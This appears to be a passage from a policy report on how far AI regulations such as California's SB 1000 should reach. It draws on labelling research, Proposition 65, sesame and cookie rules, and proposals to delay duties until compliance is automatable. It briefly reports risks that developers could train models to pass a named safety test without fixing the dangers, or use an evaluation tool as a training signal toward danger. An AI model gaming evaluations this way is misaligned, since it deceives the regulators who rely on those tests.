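| Both duties for everyone | $50.1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
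| Both duties for large operators only | $501,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Notice for everyone, audits for large operators | $600,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Separate triggers for notices and audits cost $99,000 more than a single high threshold and add 990 notices. They cost $49.5 million less than applying both duties to everyone, but leave 990 chatbots unaudited, some of which may be dangerous. A size threshold for audits is therefore easiest to justify if most users are on the large services. Otherwise, legislators could base the audit trigger on risk, for example by requiring an audit of any operator that admits children and has received several credible reports of harm.

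Legislators could divide AB 2013's requirements in the same way. Five of its twelve topics are close to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer used synthetic data. Anyone who fine-tunes a model could answer these for their own data in a few minutes. Legislators could reserve the questions about sources and collection dates for developers who train models from scratch, since those developers have the answers.

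Separate triggers can make it harder to work out what a law requires, depending on which triggers legislators choose. An operator knows whether its revenue exceeds $500 million and should know whether it allows children to use its service. Deciding whether a chatbot sustains a relationship is much harder, and would be just as hard if the law had only that trigger.

Legislators also have to check which duties depend on others. An operator cannot report how many users it referred to a crisis service unless it can recognise users in crisis, so anyone required to file the annual report must also be required to have the protocol. The protocol works without the report, so California could exempt the student from reporting without making the app's 300 users any less safe.

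## What universal warnings and labels have done in practice

A chatbot notice may take its operator an hour to add, but users may see it millions of times. If the notice misleads users or they learn to ignore it, the harm falls on the public. Researchers have measured these effects for labels on news and AI content. Older laws on chemicals, sesame and cookies provide a longer record of results.

### What readers infer from a missing warning

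If fact-checkers attach warnings to some false headlines, readers may assume that the fact-checkers have approved all the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020).

In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the ratings of headlines that carried it by 0.032 and raised the ratings of the other headlines by 0.011. Both effects are small, but the unwanted increase is about a third the size of the intended decrease. Of the participants who were asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that someone had checked the headline and found it true.

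The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp, which is harder to miss, and asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. Participants who saw no stamps said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group saw stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the rest. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines. This group was no more willing to share unstamped false headlines than the group that saw no stamps, because readers could tell that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines.

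These results seem to favour universal marking, since a missing mark misleads people less when nearly all AI content has one, but they do not show that partial labelling is worse than none. Even with a quarter of the false headlines unstamped, participants would have shared about 21% of all false headlines, down from 29.8%. If both effects stayed the same size whatever the coverage, stamps would reduce sharing overall once they covered about 32% of false headlines. The real break-even point is probably lower, because readers have less reason to trust an unstamped headline when stamps are rare.

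### Whether AI labels have the same side effect

Unlike a fact-checker's warning, an AI label describes how a picture was made, and a picture made with AI can illustrate a true story.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts and asked whether the events in them had happened. Six posts had genuine photographs and six had AI images. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, a modest effect. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

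That rise came mainly from the genuine photographs, which people were right to believe. The increase for unlabelled AI images was smaller and could have been due to chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to be sure of the difference, and that even a slight increase in trust could matter across a large platform.

Two other papers disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found an overall effect close to zero. Labels made people more inclined to think a person had made the unlabelled AI images they saw next, but also more suspicious in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

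Suspicion can also depend on whether people think they are seeing a mix of human and AI content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb profiles written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the set contained both human and AI profiles. Almost every social media feed is now such a mix, and universal marking would make that more obvious.

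### What labels do to true content

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI image. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label made little difference to whether people said they would share the post. Because every image was misleading, the experiments could not measure any harm to honest posts.

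In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 participants from the United States and the EU posts that paired true or false claims with AI images or real photographs.

| Post | Effect of having AI labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI image | People rejected it slightly more often, which was correct |
| True claim with an AI image | People rejected it more often, which was a mistake |
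| False claim with a real photograph | People believed it more often, which was a mistake |
| True claim with a real photograph | No clear change |

Labels on AI images made people slightly better at rejecting false claims, which they did correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. Overall, though, labels made participants slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones, a result that was only just statistically significant. The researchers also had to write their own true captions for the AI images because they found too few real examples.

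The third row of the table weakens the case for universal coverage. One group in the experiment saw a label on every AI image and on nothing else, while another saw some labels in the wrong places. The groups did not differ significantly in how often people believed a false claim paired with a real photograph. When every AI image is labelled, a missing label reliably indicates that a picture is not AI-generated. But people may still take the missing label as a sign that the caption is true, so someone can mislead them with an old photograph from a different war.

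Labels also affect how readers judge accurate text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a news article about universal basic income to a representative sample of 3,861 people in Britain. A note that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its accuracy rating by 0.163 on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in the policy but did not change their support for it or their general worry about misinformation.

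*Visible sources and invisible risks*, a smaller Chinese experiment by Lin and Zhang, showed 433 people AI-written posts on health and food. Participants found accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible when the posts carried a red warning that software had detected AI. The result is worse than most studies have found, and it comes from only eight posts.

Labeling political messages as AI-generated seems to have almost no effect on how persuasive they are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants who saw an authorship label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how far a message changed their views. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the study sampled over 1,500 Americans and that the average shift in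 opinion was almost ten points.

News organisations can lose readers who suspect an image is AI-generated, even if it has no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Many people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed they had seen an AI-generated image were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, whether or not they were right, and labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the images.

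All these experiments tested visible labels. California's law now requires only hidden marks from AI providers. This is partly because Becker argued, in a statement printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that visible labels imply unlabelled content is authentic. But from January 2027 large platforms must show people the information in those marks, which could also lead people to assume that unlabelled content on those platforms is authentic.

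### How often platforms show a label

The publication Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of the posts on its platform. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since the autumn, when neither California nor the EU yet required AI companies to mark their output.

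Marks disappear or go unread for several reasons:

- **Different formats.** IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's AI tool recorded an image's origin in a metadata field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google used C2PA records instead.
- **Ordinary editing.** A C2PA signature applies to the exact contents of a file, so cropping the picture or saving it in another format breaks it. Editing software can write a new record that links to the old one, but WITNESS found that its absence was among the most common reasons for losing provenance data.
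- **Removal or poor display.** In a Washington Post test reproduced by the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the C2PA data on an AI video. Only YouTube showed a notice, and users had to open the video's description to see it.

These audits do not measure what share of all AI content online has a mark. That share is probably lower than the one the audits found, because they covered tools from large companies, most of which had promised to mark their output.

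They do suggest that platforms are the bigger obstacle. If large companies' tools made 95 of every 100 AI images people post, and platforms labelled a third of those 95, people would see about 32 labels. If small providers marked the other five as well, people would see about two more. If platforms instead labelled two-thirds of the 95, people would see 63. The five could still matter more than their number suggests, because someone who wants to deceive people has a reason to choose a tool that does not mark its output.

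Some large AI companies have not met their duties either. In August 2026, days after the laws in California and the EU took effect, Indicator and WITNESS looked for the public detection tools that providers now had to offer. They found tools for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the tools. The small providers that SB 1000 added in September are allowed to link to somebody else's tool instead of building one, but few good ones seem to exist.

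### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to posts on Facebook and Instagram when it found signs of AI in a file's metadata. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a picture he had taken of a basketball game. Adobe's editing software recorded in the file that some AI tools had been used, and Meta's system treated a small repair much like a picture made entirely by AI.

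Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info" on 1 July, with an explanation that users could open. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe this as a hurried response to the backlash. In September, Meta moved the label into a menu for content that people had only edited with AI, but kept it visible on fully generated content.

Meta's new label wording made a weaker claim, so it was wrong less often, but it also told viewers less. Until Meta separated the two cases, the same two-word label could appear on a small edit and an invented scene. The difference matters because readers tend to assume the most extensive use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how to credit AI use in social media feeds, cites research by Altay and Gilardi that linked distrust of AI-labelled headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work.

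Poor wording and a crude signal caused most of the harm here. A size threshold would not have helped, because the photographers used software from one of the largest companies in the field. SB 1000's distinction between created and altered content addresses part of the problem, but platforms will still have to explain it in words people understand.

### Proposition 65 and defensive warnings

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before they knowingly expose anyone to a chemical the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries. Californians see the warnings in car parks, hotels and restaurants, and on products from handbags to garden hoses.

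A business does not need to warn people if the exposure is low enough, but it has to prove that if it is sued. A sign might cost $50, but laboratory tests and an expert's report can cost thousands of dollars. The penalty for a missing warning can reach $2,500 per violation per day, and there is no penalty for an unnecessary one. This is one reason many businesses put up a sign without finding out whether there is any danger.

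Private enforcement adds to the pressure. Anyone can sue on the public's behalf after giving 60 days' notice, keep a quarter of any penalty and recover legal fees. In 2017 private plaintiffs reached 688 settlements worth about $26 million, and around three-quarters of the money went to lawyers' fees and costs. One group spent years suing coffee sellers over acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans roast. In 2018 it won a ruling that the sellers had to warn customers, but the state then exempted coffee by regulation because the evidence did not show that drinking it posed a significant cancer risk.

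The law exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees. This protects a corner café from lawsuits but has not prevented excessive warnings, because most of them come from larger businesses. The exemption doesn't fully protect small manufacturers either, since a large shop that sells their goods may still require a warning or a laboratory report. Excessive warnings therefore result mainly from the burden of proof, the one-sided penalties and the rewards for suing, and only in small part from universal coverage. The warnings were also vague, and so less useful, because for decades a sign did not have to name any chemical. California has since tightened that rule, and businesses have until 2028 to add a chemical's name to the short warnings on products.

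Defenders of Proposition 65 argue that its main benefit is that companies reformulate products so they no longer need a warning. In 2008 several makers of crisps and chips agreed to reduce acrylamide to settle a case brought by the state. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had their caramel colouring changed in 2012, after California listed a chemical in it. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Silent Spring Institute later interviewed people at 32 manufacturers and retailers, and 78% said the law had led their companies to reformulate products. Most of the companies were large and were describing their own conduct, but the crisp and cola cases support their account. People in other states benefited too, since a national company rarely makes a separate recipe for California.

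Under Proposition 65, a manufacturer can remove lead from a product and stop warning about it. An image generator cannot stop producing AI images, so AI marking mostly lacks this advantage. However, a provider knows without testing that its output comes from AI, so a duty to mark all of it creates less uncertainty than Proposition 65 does. The EU's deepfake labeling duty resembles Proposition 65 more closely, because it also gives a cautious business a reason to label everything.

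### Why bakers added sesame

The FASTER Act, which President Biden signed in April 2021, made sesame the ninth major allergen under American food law. Since 1 January 2023, manufacturers have had to name sesame on the label of any packaged food that contains it. About 1.6 million Americans are allergic to sesame, and their advocates had campaigned for the law for years.

Adding a word to a label is cheap, but food safety rules also require manufacturers to keep major allergens out of products not meant to contain them. Sesame seeds are small and stick to equipment, so a bakery that makes both seeded and plain buns has to clean its production lines thoroughly or separate them. A "may contain sesame" statement does not excuse it from precautions. Some companies instead added a little sesame flour to all their buns and listed it as an ingredient. As a result, sesame was added to bread at Olive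 Garden, Wendy's and Chick-fil-A that people with the allergy had been eating safely.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that it did not support adding allergens to food as a way to comply with labeling rules, but that the law allowed it. In 2024 it warned Bimbo Bakeries, one of the country's largest bread makers, for listing sesame and nuts as ingredients of products that did not contain them. A company could therefore comply by adding the allergen, but not by listing it as a precaution when the product did not contain it.

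An exemption for small bakeries would have changed little, because the best-known cases involved national chains and their suppliers. The harm came from two rules that together made it expensive to keep sesame out of food and almost free to add it. Legislators would have missed this if they had looked only at the price of the label.

The law did help allergic shoppers. Before 2023, a manufacturer could list sesame under "spices" or "natural flavors", so shoppers had to guess or call the company. They now have fewer kinds of bread but can trust more of the labels. It is hard to tell whether they are better off overall without a count of the products that changed, though families who lost a safe brand of bread have good reason to feel worse off.

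Something similar could happen with AI labels. A photo app that has to label AI-edited pictures might find it cheaper to run every picture through an AI filter and label them all than to keep track of which ones its users have edited. The labels would be accurate, but nobody could use the app to share an unaltered photograph.

### Cookie notices and habit

Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often so that advertisers can recognise the person later. Since a 2009 amendment to the EU's ePrivacy Directive, websites have needed consent for any cookie that is not strictly necessary. The rule has no size threshold, so a village choir that uses a standard tool to count its visitors needs consent, as a newspaper does. The GDPR set a stricter standard for consent in 2018, after which consent notices became much more common.

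People learn to click away notices that appear everywhere. *Trained to Accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested different consent dialogs on about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a standard software licence, the more readily people accepted it, which suggests that years of meaningless dialogs had taught them to agree without reading.

Many cookie consent notices were also badly designed, often on purpose. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) found that only 11.8% of the notices it examined on popular British websites met minimum legal requirements. In the paper's experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) estimated from experiments on a German website that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party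 cookies if notices strictly followed the GDPR's principles. Websites that depend on advertising therefore had a strong reason to make refusal tedious.

Universal coverage did more harm with cookie consent than under Proposition 65 or the sesame law. Someone who visits 50 websites may have to answer the same question 50 times. Exempting small sites would have reduced the number of notices, but it would also have let the same few advertising companies track people across all the exempt sites without asking. Legislators could have avoided this tradeoff by letting people answer once in their browser.

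The rules have also reduced tracking somewhat. Researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford found 22% fewer third-party cookies on European news sites in July 2018 than in April, before the GDPR applied, although some sites may have removed them only temporarily. In January 2022 the French regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Both companies then made refusal easier, so design rules backed by penalties improved the notices without exempting anyone from showing them.

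In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the cookie consent requirement for some harmless uses, requiring sites to offer a one-click refusal and respect it for six months, and eventually letting browsers send people's choices automatically. Software would then handle most of the consent requests that people now answer themselves. Hidden marks on AI content already work this way. A small provider can add them without interrupting anyone, and only platforms have to decide when a picture needs a visible notice.

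## A proposal to delay duties until compliance is cheap

California extended its marking law to everyone after the bill's author said that marking had become cheap. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published in January 2026, the American legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier propose that legislators enact some duties now but have them take effect only once someone has shown that AI tools can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. They call this an automatability trigger.

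Unlike a size threshold, an automatability trigger postpones the duty for everyone, so even the smallest company covered should be able to comply cheaply when the duty starts.

The proposal is also a political bargain. O'Keefe worries more about regulating too late and Frazier about regulating too early, as they explain in the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026). Supporters of regulation would agree to wait, and opponents would accept a law that binds them later. A fixed start date could serve the same purpose, but *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that nobody can choose the right date while the pace of AI progress is so uncertain.

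### The sample clause

The paper illustrates the idea with a hypothetical bill that would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain AI models without permission. The bill would cover a model if the computing power used to train it cost more than $10 million and the model gave substantial help to someone without advanced training who wanted to engineer a pathogen. Help would count as substantial if it raised the person's chance of success by 50%, or halved the cost, compared with using the internet alone.

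Developers currently rely heavily on human experts to test for this. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found an automated system that meets four conditions:

- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
- It wrongly flags at most 1% of the models outside the law and misses at most 1% of those inside it.
- Every firm subject to the law can use it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
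- It produces a summary that a person can easily interpret and review.

The figures are placeholders. At $10,000, the test would cost at most 0.1% of what a covered developer spent on training, while a $200,000 expert evaluation could cost up to 2%. The tool would make it cheap to check whether a law covers a model, which would remove one of the main objections to laws that apply only to models with dangerous capabilities.

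The accuracy condition is much harder to meet than the price condition. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to test it on about 300 of them without a single miss. That many probably don't exist, and building them for the test would work against the goal of safety. Even an accurate tool would raise false alarms. If ten of every 1,000 models were dangerous, a tool with 1% error rates would flag about ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones, so the human review matters. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* adds in a footnote that a malicious developer could use the tool as a training signal, rewarding a model whenever the tool judged it more dangerous.

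### Who decides, and how to measure cost

The sample clause leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce's "reasonable discretion". O'Keefe and Frazier admit that it doesn't force the secretary to decide, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay the law well beyond what legislators intended. Legislators could add a deadline, and companies might challenge the decision in court.

The price of a test is easy to check, but it leaves out the time employees spend preparing the model and reviewing the result. A limit on total working hours would include that time but would be easier to dispute. For a proposed federal reporting rule on AI, officials expected 333 hours of work in the first year, while Rinehart got estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours from three language models. Three of these four estimates would have fallen below a statutory limit of 500 hours, and opponents would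 have cited the fourth.

### Which work AI can take over

According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, AI systems could evaluate other models, search them for weaknesses, compile and file transparency reports, and do much of the cybersecurity work. They could also monitor for incidents and report them, follow changes in the law, train employees, and write to regulators.

They could not guard a data centre, though, or replace people where a law requires human testers. They also could not shorten a fixed waiting period, such as six months before a developer may release a model's weights. Some duties in current AI laws also need people. Colorado requires human review, and California's child-safety tests for chatbots need children and parents.

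O'Keefe suggests in the podcast that legislators may have some reason to prefer duties that AI can perform. That preference is sensible for a form that nobody needs to write by hand, but it would be a mistake for Colorado's review, which lets a rejected applicant have a person reconsider the software's recommendation.

### Ohm's prediction of near-zero cost

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), predicting that AI will make compliance so cheap that "we should consider most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever". Ohm argues that compliance is mostly a simpler kind of legal work, and that AI can already do a good deal of legal work. In randomised experiments that the paper cites, law students worked faster with AI tools and did better on most tasks.

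Ohm tests the prediction on the EU's AI Act. Much of the Act requires companies to produce system descriptions, summaries of training data, instructions or training materials for employees, all of which language models can draft. They can also help with cybersecurity, though Ohm expects companies to need human experts for some of it.

A German copyright case is a more concrete example. EU law lets people copy online material for data mining unless the owner has objected in a "machine readable" way. A trial court in Hamburg reasoned that an objection in ordinary English could qualify, because language models can now find and interpret a website's terms of service. On this reading, the duty to respect objections covers more of them as AI improves, much like a duty with an automatability trigger. But the court set no limit on price, so a small organisation might have to pay for a model to read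 the terms of every site it copies.

Ohm defines compliance burden narrowly, to cover paperwork, interpretation and coordination but not changes to a company's products or behaviour. The prediction therefore excludes the cost of designing a watermark that survives a screenshot, however large. Ohm also accepts that AI tools cost money to run, that ambiguous rules resist automation, and that some duties require people to consult each other. Legislators might also write much more complicated laws if they believed that software would handle them.

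Ohm replies to sceptics that if AI makes too many mistakes for routine compliance work, the case for regulating it becomes stronger. That may be true, but small firms would then face more regulation and still have to do the paperwork by hand. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* is more cautious. It expects larger costs to remain and discusses what legislators should do before the tools arrive, which Ohm largely leaves open.

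### What the tools do in practice

Drafting a document is only part of the job, because someone has to trust the result. Corporate Compliance Insights' *You Built Compliance Automation Tool. Everybody Hates It* describes employees who run their old checks beside a new automated system for "one more cycle" and months later are still running both, so the company pays for the tool without saving labour. The article also reports that 63% of organisations named complex, scattered data as a top barrier to effective compliance, which gives employees a good reason to check the software's output.

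Some distrust may be justified. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that an anonymous article accused Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million that sold AI-powered security and privacy certification, of producing identical audit reports and fabricating evidence. Delve disputes the allegations and says the reports look alike because they follow standard industry templates. Several customers say they are moving to competitors. Whatever the truth, the dispute shows why an official who certifies a tool would have to examine the work behind its reports.

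Neither article measures how much a small firm saves after paying for the software and checking its output. An automatability trigger would need that figure, and evidence that AI can write a good compliance report does not supply it.

### Waiting for tools while harm continues

A dangerous use of AI may spread before anyone has built a cheap way to comply with a law against it. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that AI systems too weak to automate compliance probably pose less risk, at least where the risk grows with general ability. This argument is more persuasive for engineered pathogens than for voice cloning, because software can imitate a voice without being able to automate compliance. Frazier also points out in the podcast that a companion chatbot can influence young users without much computing power.

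In the same conversation, Frazier suggests a backstop under which the law would take effect after, say, 18 months or three years even if no tool existed. Rozenshtein and colleagues also discuss car emissions, where regulators have often set a standard and a deadline before the technology to meet them existed. A deadline gives companies a reason to make compliance cheap. If the law waits for a cheap tool and has no backstop, companies can delay the duty by not building one or by arguing that the existing tools are too expensive.

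O'Keefe answers that antitrust law would probably stop companies from agreeing not to build a tool, and that an outsider could build one using an open-weight model. One successful seller would be enough for the law to take effect. But that seller would have few customers until then, and would have to invest without knowing whether the secretary would approve the tool. The paper proposes subsidies and advance promises to buy such tools, which would reduce that risk. It also suggests waiting for several sellers, since a single approved seller could charge high prices.

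### Paperwork that misses the purpose

Once a law names a test, a developer could train a model to pass it without fixing dangers the test does not measure. Frazier doubts that firms would have much reason to do this, because the tool would only report on what they already do and would not reward good results. That reply is weak because avoiding a fine is a reward. The paper also suggests that regulators might inspect users of approved tools less often, which would make a good result more valuable. O'Keefe concedes that the problem affects any measure and leaves it to legislators to choose better ones.

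Cheap reports can also overwhelm the regulators who have to read them. If 5,000 firms each used AI to file a 40-page report, a regulator would receive 200,000 pages. At one minute a page, reading them would take one person more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of working time. Colorado budgeted for 40% of one employee to enforce its law on automated decisions. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* describes a similar problem, in which whistleblowers using AI to search public data have already filed a large number of complaints about fraud against the US government, some of them potentially false.

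O'Keefe and Frazier propose giving regulators their own AI systems to analyse filings and answer companies' questions within seconds. Companies might share more if the systems could advise them without showing officials their confidential documents. These systems would handle the volume of filings and questions, but two similar AI systems could make the same mistake, so officials would still need to check some cases themselves.

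### Europe's conditional start date

No legislature appears to have adopted an automatability trigger as of early December 2026. O'Keefe said in the podcast that the sample clause was not ready for members of Congress to copy into a bill.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) made a related proposal. It would have linked the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards or other support, because delays in providing these threatened to raise the cost of compliance. Systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, would have had to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*. But the Commission would not have had to show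 that compliance was cheap or that AI could do the work.

CADE Project's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that businesses would face "a moving target". Members of the European Parliament replaced the condition with fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, and the final law kept the fixed dates. For hiring tools and other listed uses, the date is 2 December 2027, which the Commission had proposed as a backstop.

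### What SB 1000 would have had to prove

SB 1000 could have used an automatability trigger to decide when small providers had to start marking their output. The million-user threshold would have stayed in place until, for example, California's Department of Technology certified a suitable marking tool. Large providers would have had to mark their output in the meantime. The table adapts the four conditions in the sample clause to marking.

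| Condition | What the department would have checked | Evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether a tool can tell small publishers if the law covers them | Weak, because the Act does not settle whether an adapter counts as a system |
| Accuracy | How often marks survive ordinary editing, and how often checking tools are wrong | Poor: in August, Indicator and WITNESS fooled all but one of the checking tools they found |
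| Price | The full cost to a small provider, including setup and checking | No estimate from either chamber's policy committee |
| Readable result | Whether the provider can see which required details are in the mark | Probably good for metadata, which software can display |

The department might have been able to certify a cheap tool for adding metadata, but it would have struggled to certify a cheap tool whose marks were "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as the Act requires. Before extending the duty to everyone, legislators would have had to decide which kind of mark needed to be cheap.

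The delay would also have had a drawback, because small image generators could have kept producing unmarked fakes. A backstop date would have limited that period and given small providers a deadline to prepare for. SB 1000 instead applied to them from the day Newsom signed it.

Even with a free tool, the hobbyist could still owe penalties of $5,000 a day if the tool failed without their noticing. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests presuming that a firm complied if it used an approved tool properly, unless the regulator can show otherwise. That protection could be worth more than the tool to someone who spent $200 on a model.

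## The argument from low cost to universal coverage, premise by premise

Senator Becker defended SB 1000's wider coverage on the ground that marking costs little. Low cost supports a universal duty only if several other things are also true. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The duty is cheap for the smallest party it covers, counting the coverage check and legal exposure.
2. That party is able to perform it.
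3. Covering each extra party brings a benefit, or leaving it out does harm.
4. The mark, notice or report keeps its meaning when everyone produces one.
5. Officials can enforce the duty across so many parties.

If all five premises hold, a size threshold saves small parties very little and deprives the public of some benefit, so legislators should drop it. A costlier duty may still be worth imposing on everyone, but legislators then have to show that its benefit is large enough to justify the cost.

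### Cheap for the smallest party

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that covering too many companies often does almost no harm. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a required nutrition label is process. A process rule that applies too broadly makes some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, a risk they call "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. Their list of 15 process measures includes labels on AI-generated content.

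However, their evidence on cost comes from the largest companies, so it doesn't show that a label is cheap for a hobbyist. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out even the most burdensome measures. Their example of harmless over-coverage is a register of systems above a cost or compute threshold, and any company included by mistake would probably be rich.

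Small firms' compliance costs are hard to measure. *Does Size Matter?*, Bradford's economic analysis of small-business exemptions, notes that agencies have a political reason to underestimate the cost of their rules and that firms have one to exaggerate it. Many studies also compare large firms under the full rule with small firms under a weaker version. Even so, most of the studies Bradford reviewed found that larger firms pay less for compliance in proportion to their size. In one, firms with fewer than 20 employees spent an estimated $6,975 per employee on all federal regulation in 2000, about 60% more than larger firms.

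The GDPR applies to small app makers as well as large ones, so it gives some idea of how small suppliers react to a broad law. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019, estimates that the law drove about a third of apps from the Google Play Store. The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much, so many of the missing apps would have been popular.

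Other researchers dispute that the GDPR caused the exits. In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), they point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time. The number of apps began to fall more than a month before the law applied, and Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop. The one-third figure is therefore weak evidence about compliance costs.

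The developers' own answers are more useful. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. More than a third complained that they did not know the law's details. One developer had withdrawn several small apps to minimise risk while the legal situation was uncertain. The GDPR requires far more than a mark on a picture, but uncertainty about liability can lead people to withdraw their products even when the engineering is cheap. California's penalty of $5,000 a day gives a hobbyist a similar reason to withdraw a model.

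### Able to comply

Some parties could not comply even if somebody else paid. The hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model cannot stop downloaders from deleting the marking step, and may be unable to find out what data the original developer used. Other duties cannot be scaled down for a small firm. Bradford gives the example of a rule requiring one portable toilet for every 50 workers, since a firm with one worker cannot install a fiftieth of a toilet. A firm whose owner makes every hiring decision has the same difficulty with Colorado's draft rule on independent reviewers.

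An excuse clause such as "to the extent it is technically feasible" helps, but a specific list of what a small party must do would cost less to follow than a demanding duty with a vague excuse.

### A benefit from each added party

Suppose a duty costs each of ten large developers $200,000 and each of 100,000 small ones $2,000. Covering only the large developers costs $2 million in total. Covering the small ones too adds $200 million, even though each pays a hundredth as much. Extending the duty to them is therefore worthwhile only if the average small developer's compliance benefits the public by more than $2,000.

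Most small developers will never cause serious harm, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from a few cases. If compliance prevents harm at one small developer in 100, the harm prevented must average $200,000 per case, and if at one in 1,000, $2 million. A fake recording that deceives a company's finance department could cause a $200,000 loss, but $2 million losses are surely much rarer.

If 5% of the small developers withdrew their products instead of complying, and each product was worth $10,000 to its users, the total cost would rise further, to $240 million. The break-even benefit would then be $2,400 per added developer.

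Bradford uses a model that shows where a threshold should go. Compliance has a fixed cost, F, and a variable cost that grows with size, S, at a rate a. The benefit grows with size at a rate b. An exemption makes sense where cost exceeds benefit:

F + aS > bS, which means S < F / (b − a)

For example, if the fixed cost is $2,000 and each monthly user adds $0.10 to the cost and $0.50 to the benefit, the break-even size is $2,000 divided by $0.40, or 5,000 users. On these invented figures, California's old threshold of one million users would be 200 times too high, but having no threshold would also be a mistake. If the fixed cost fell to $20, the break-even size would be 50 users.

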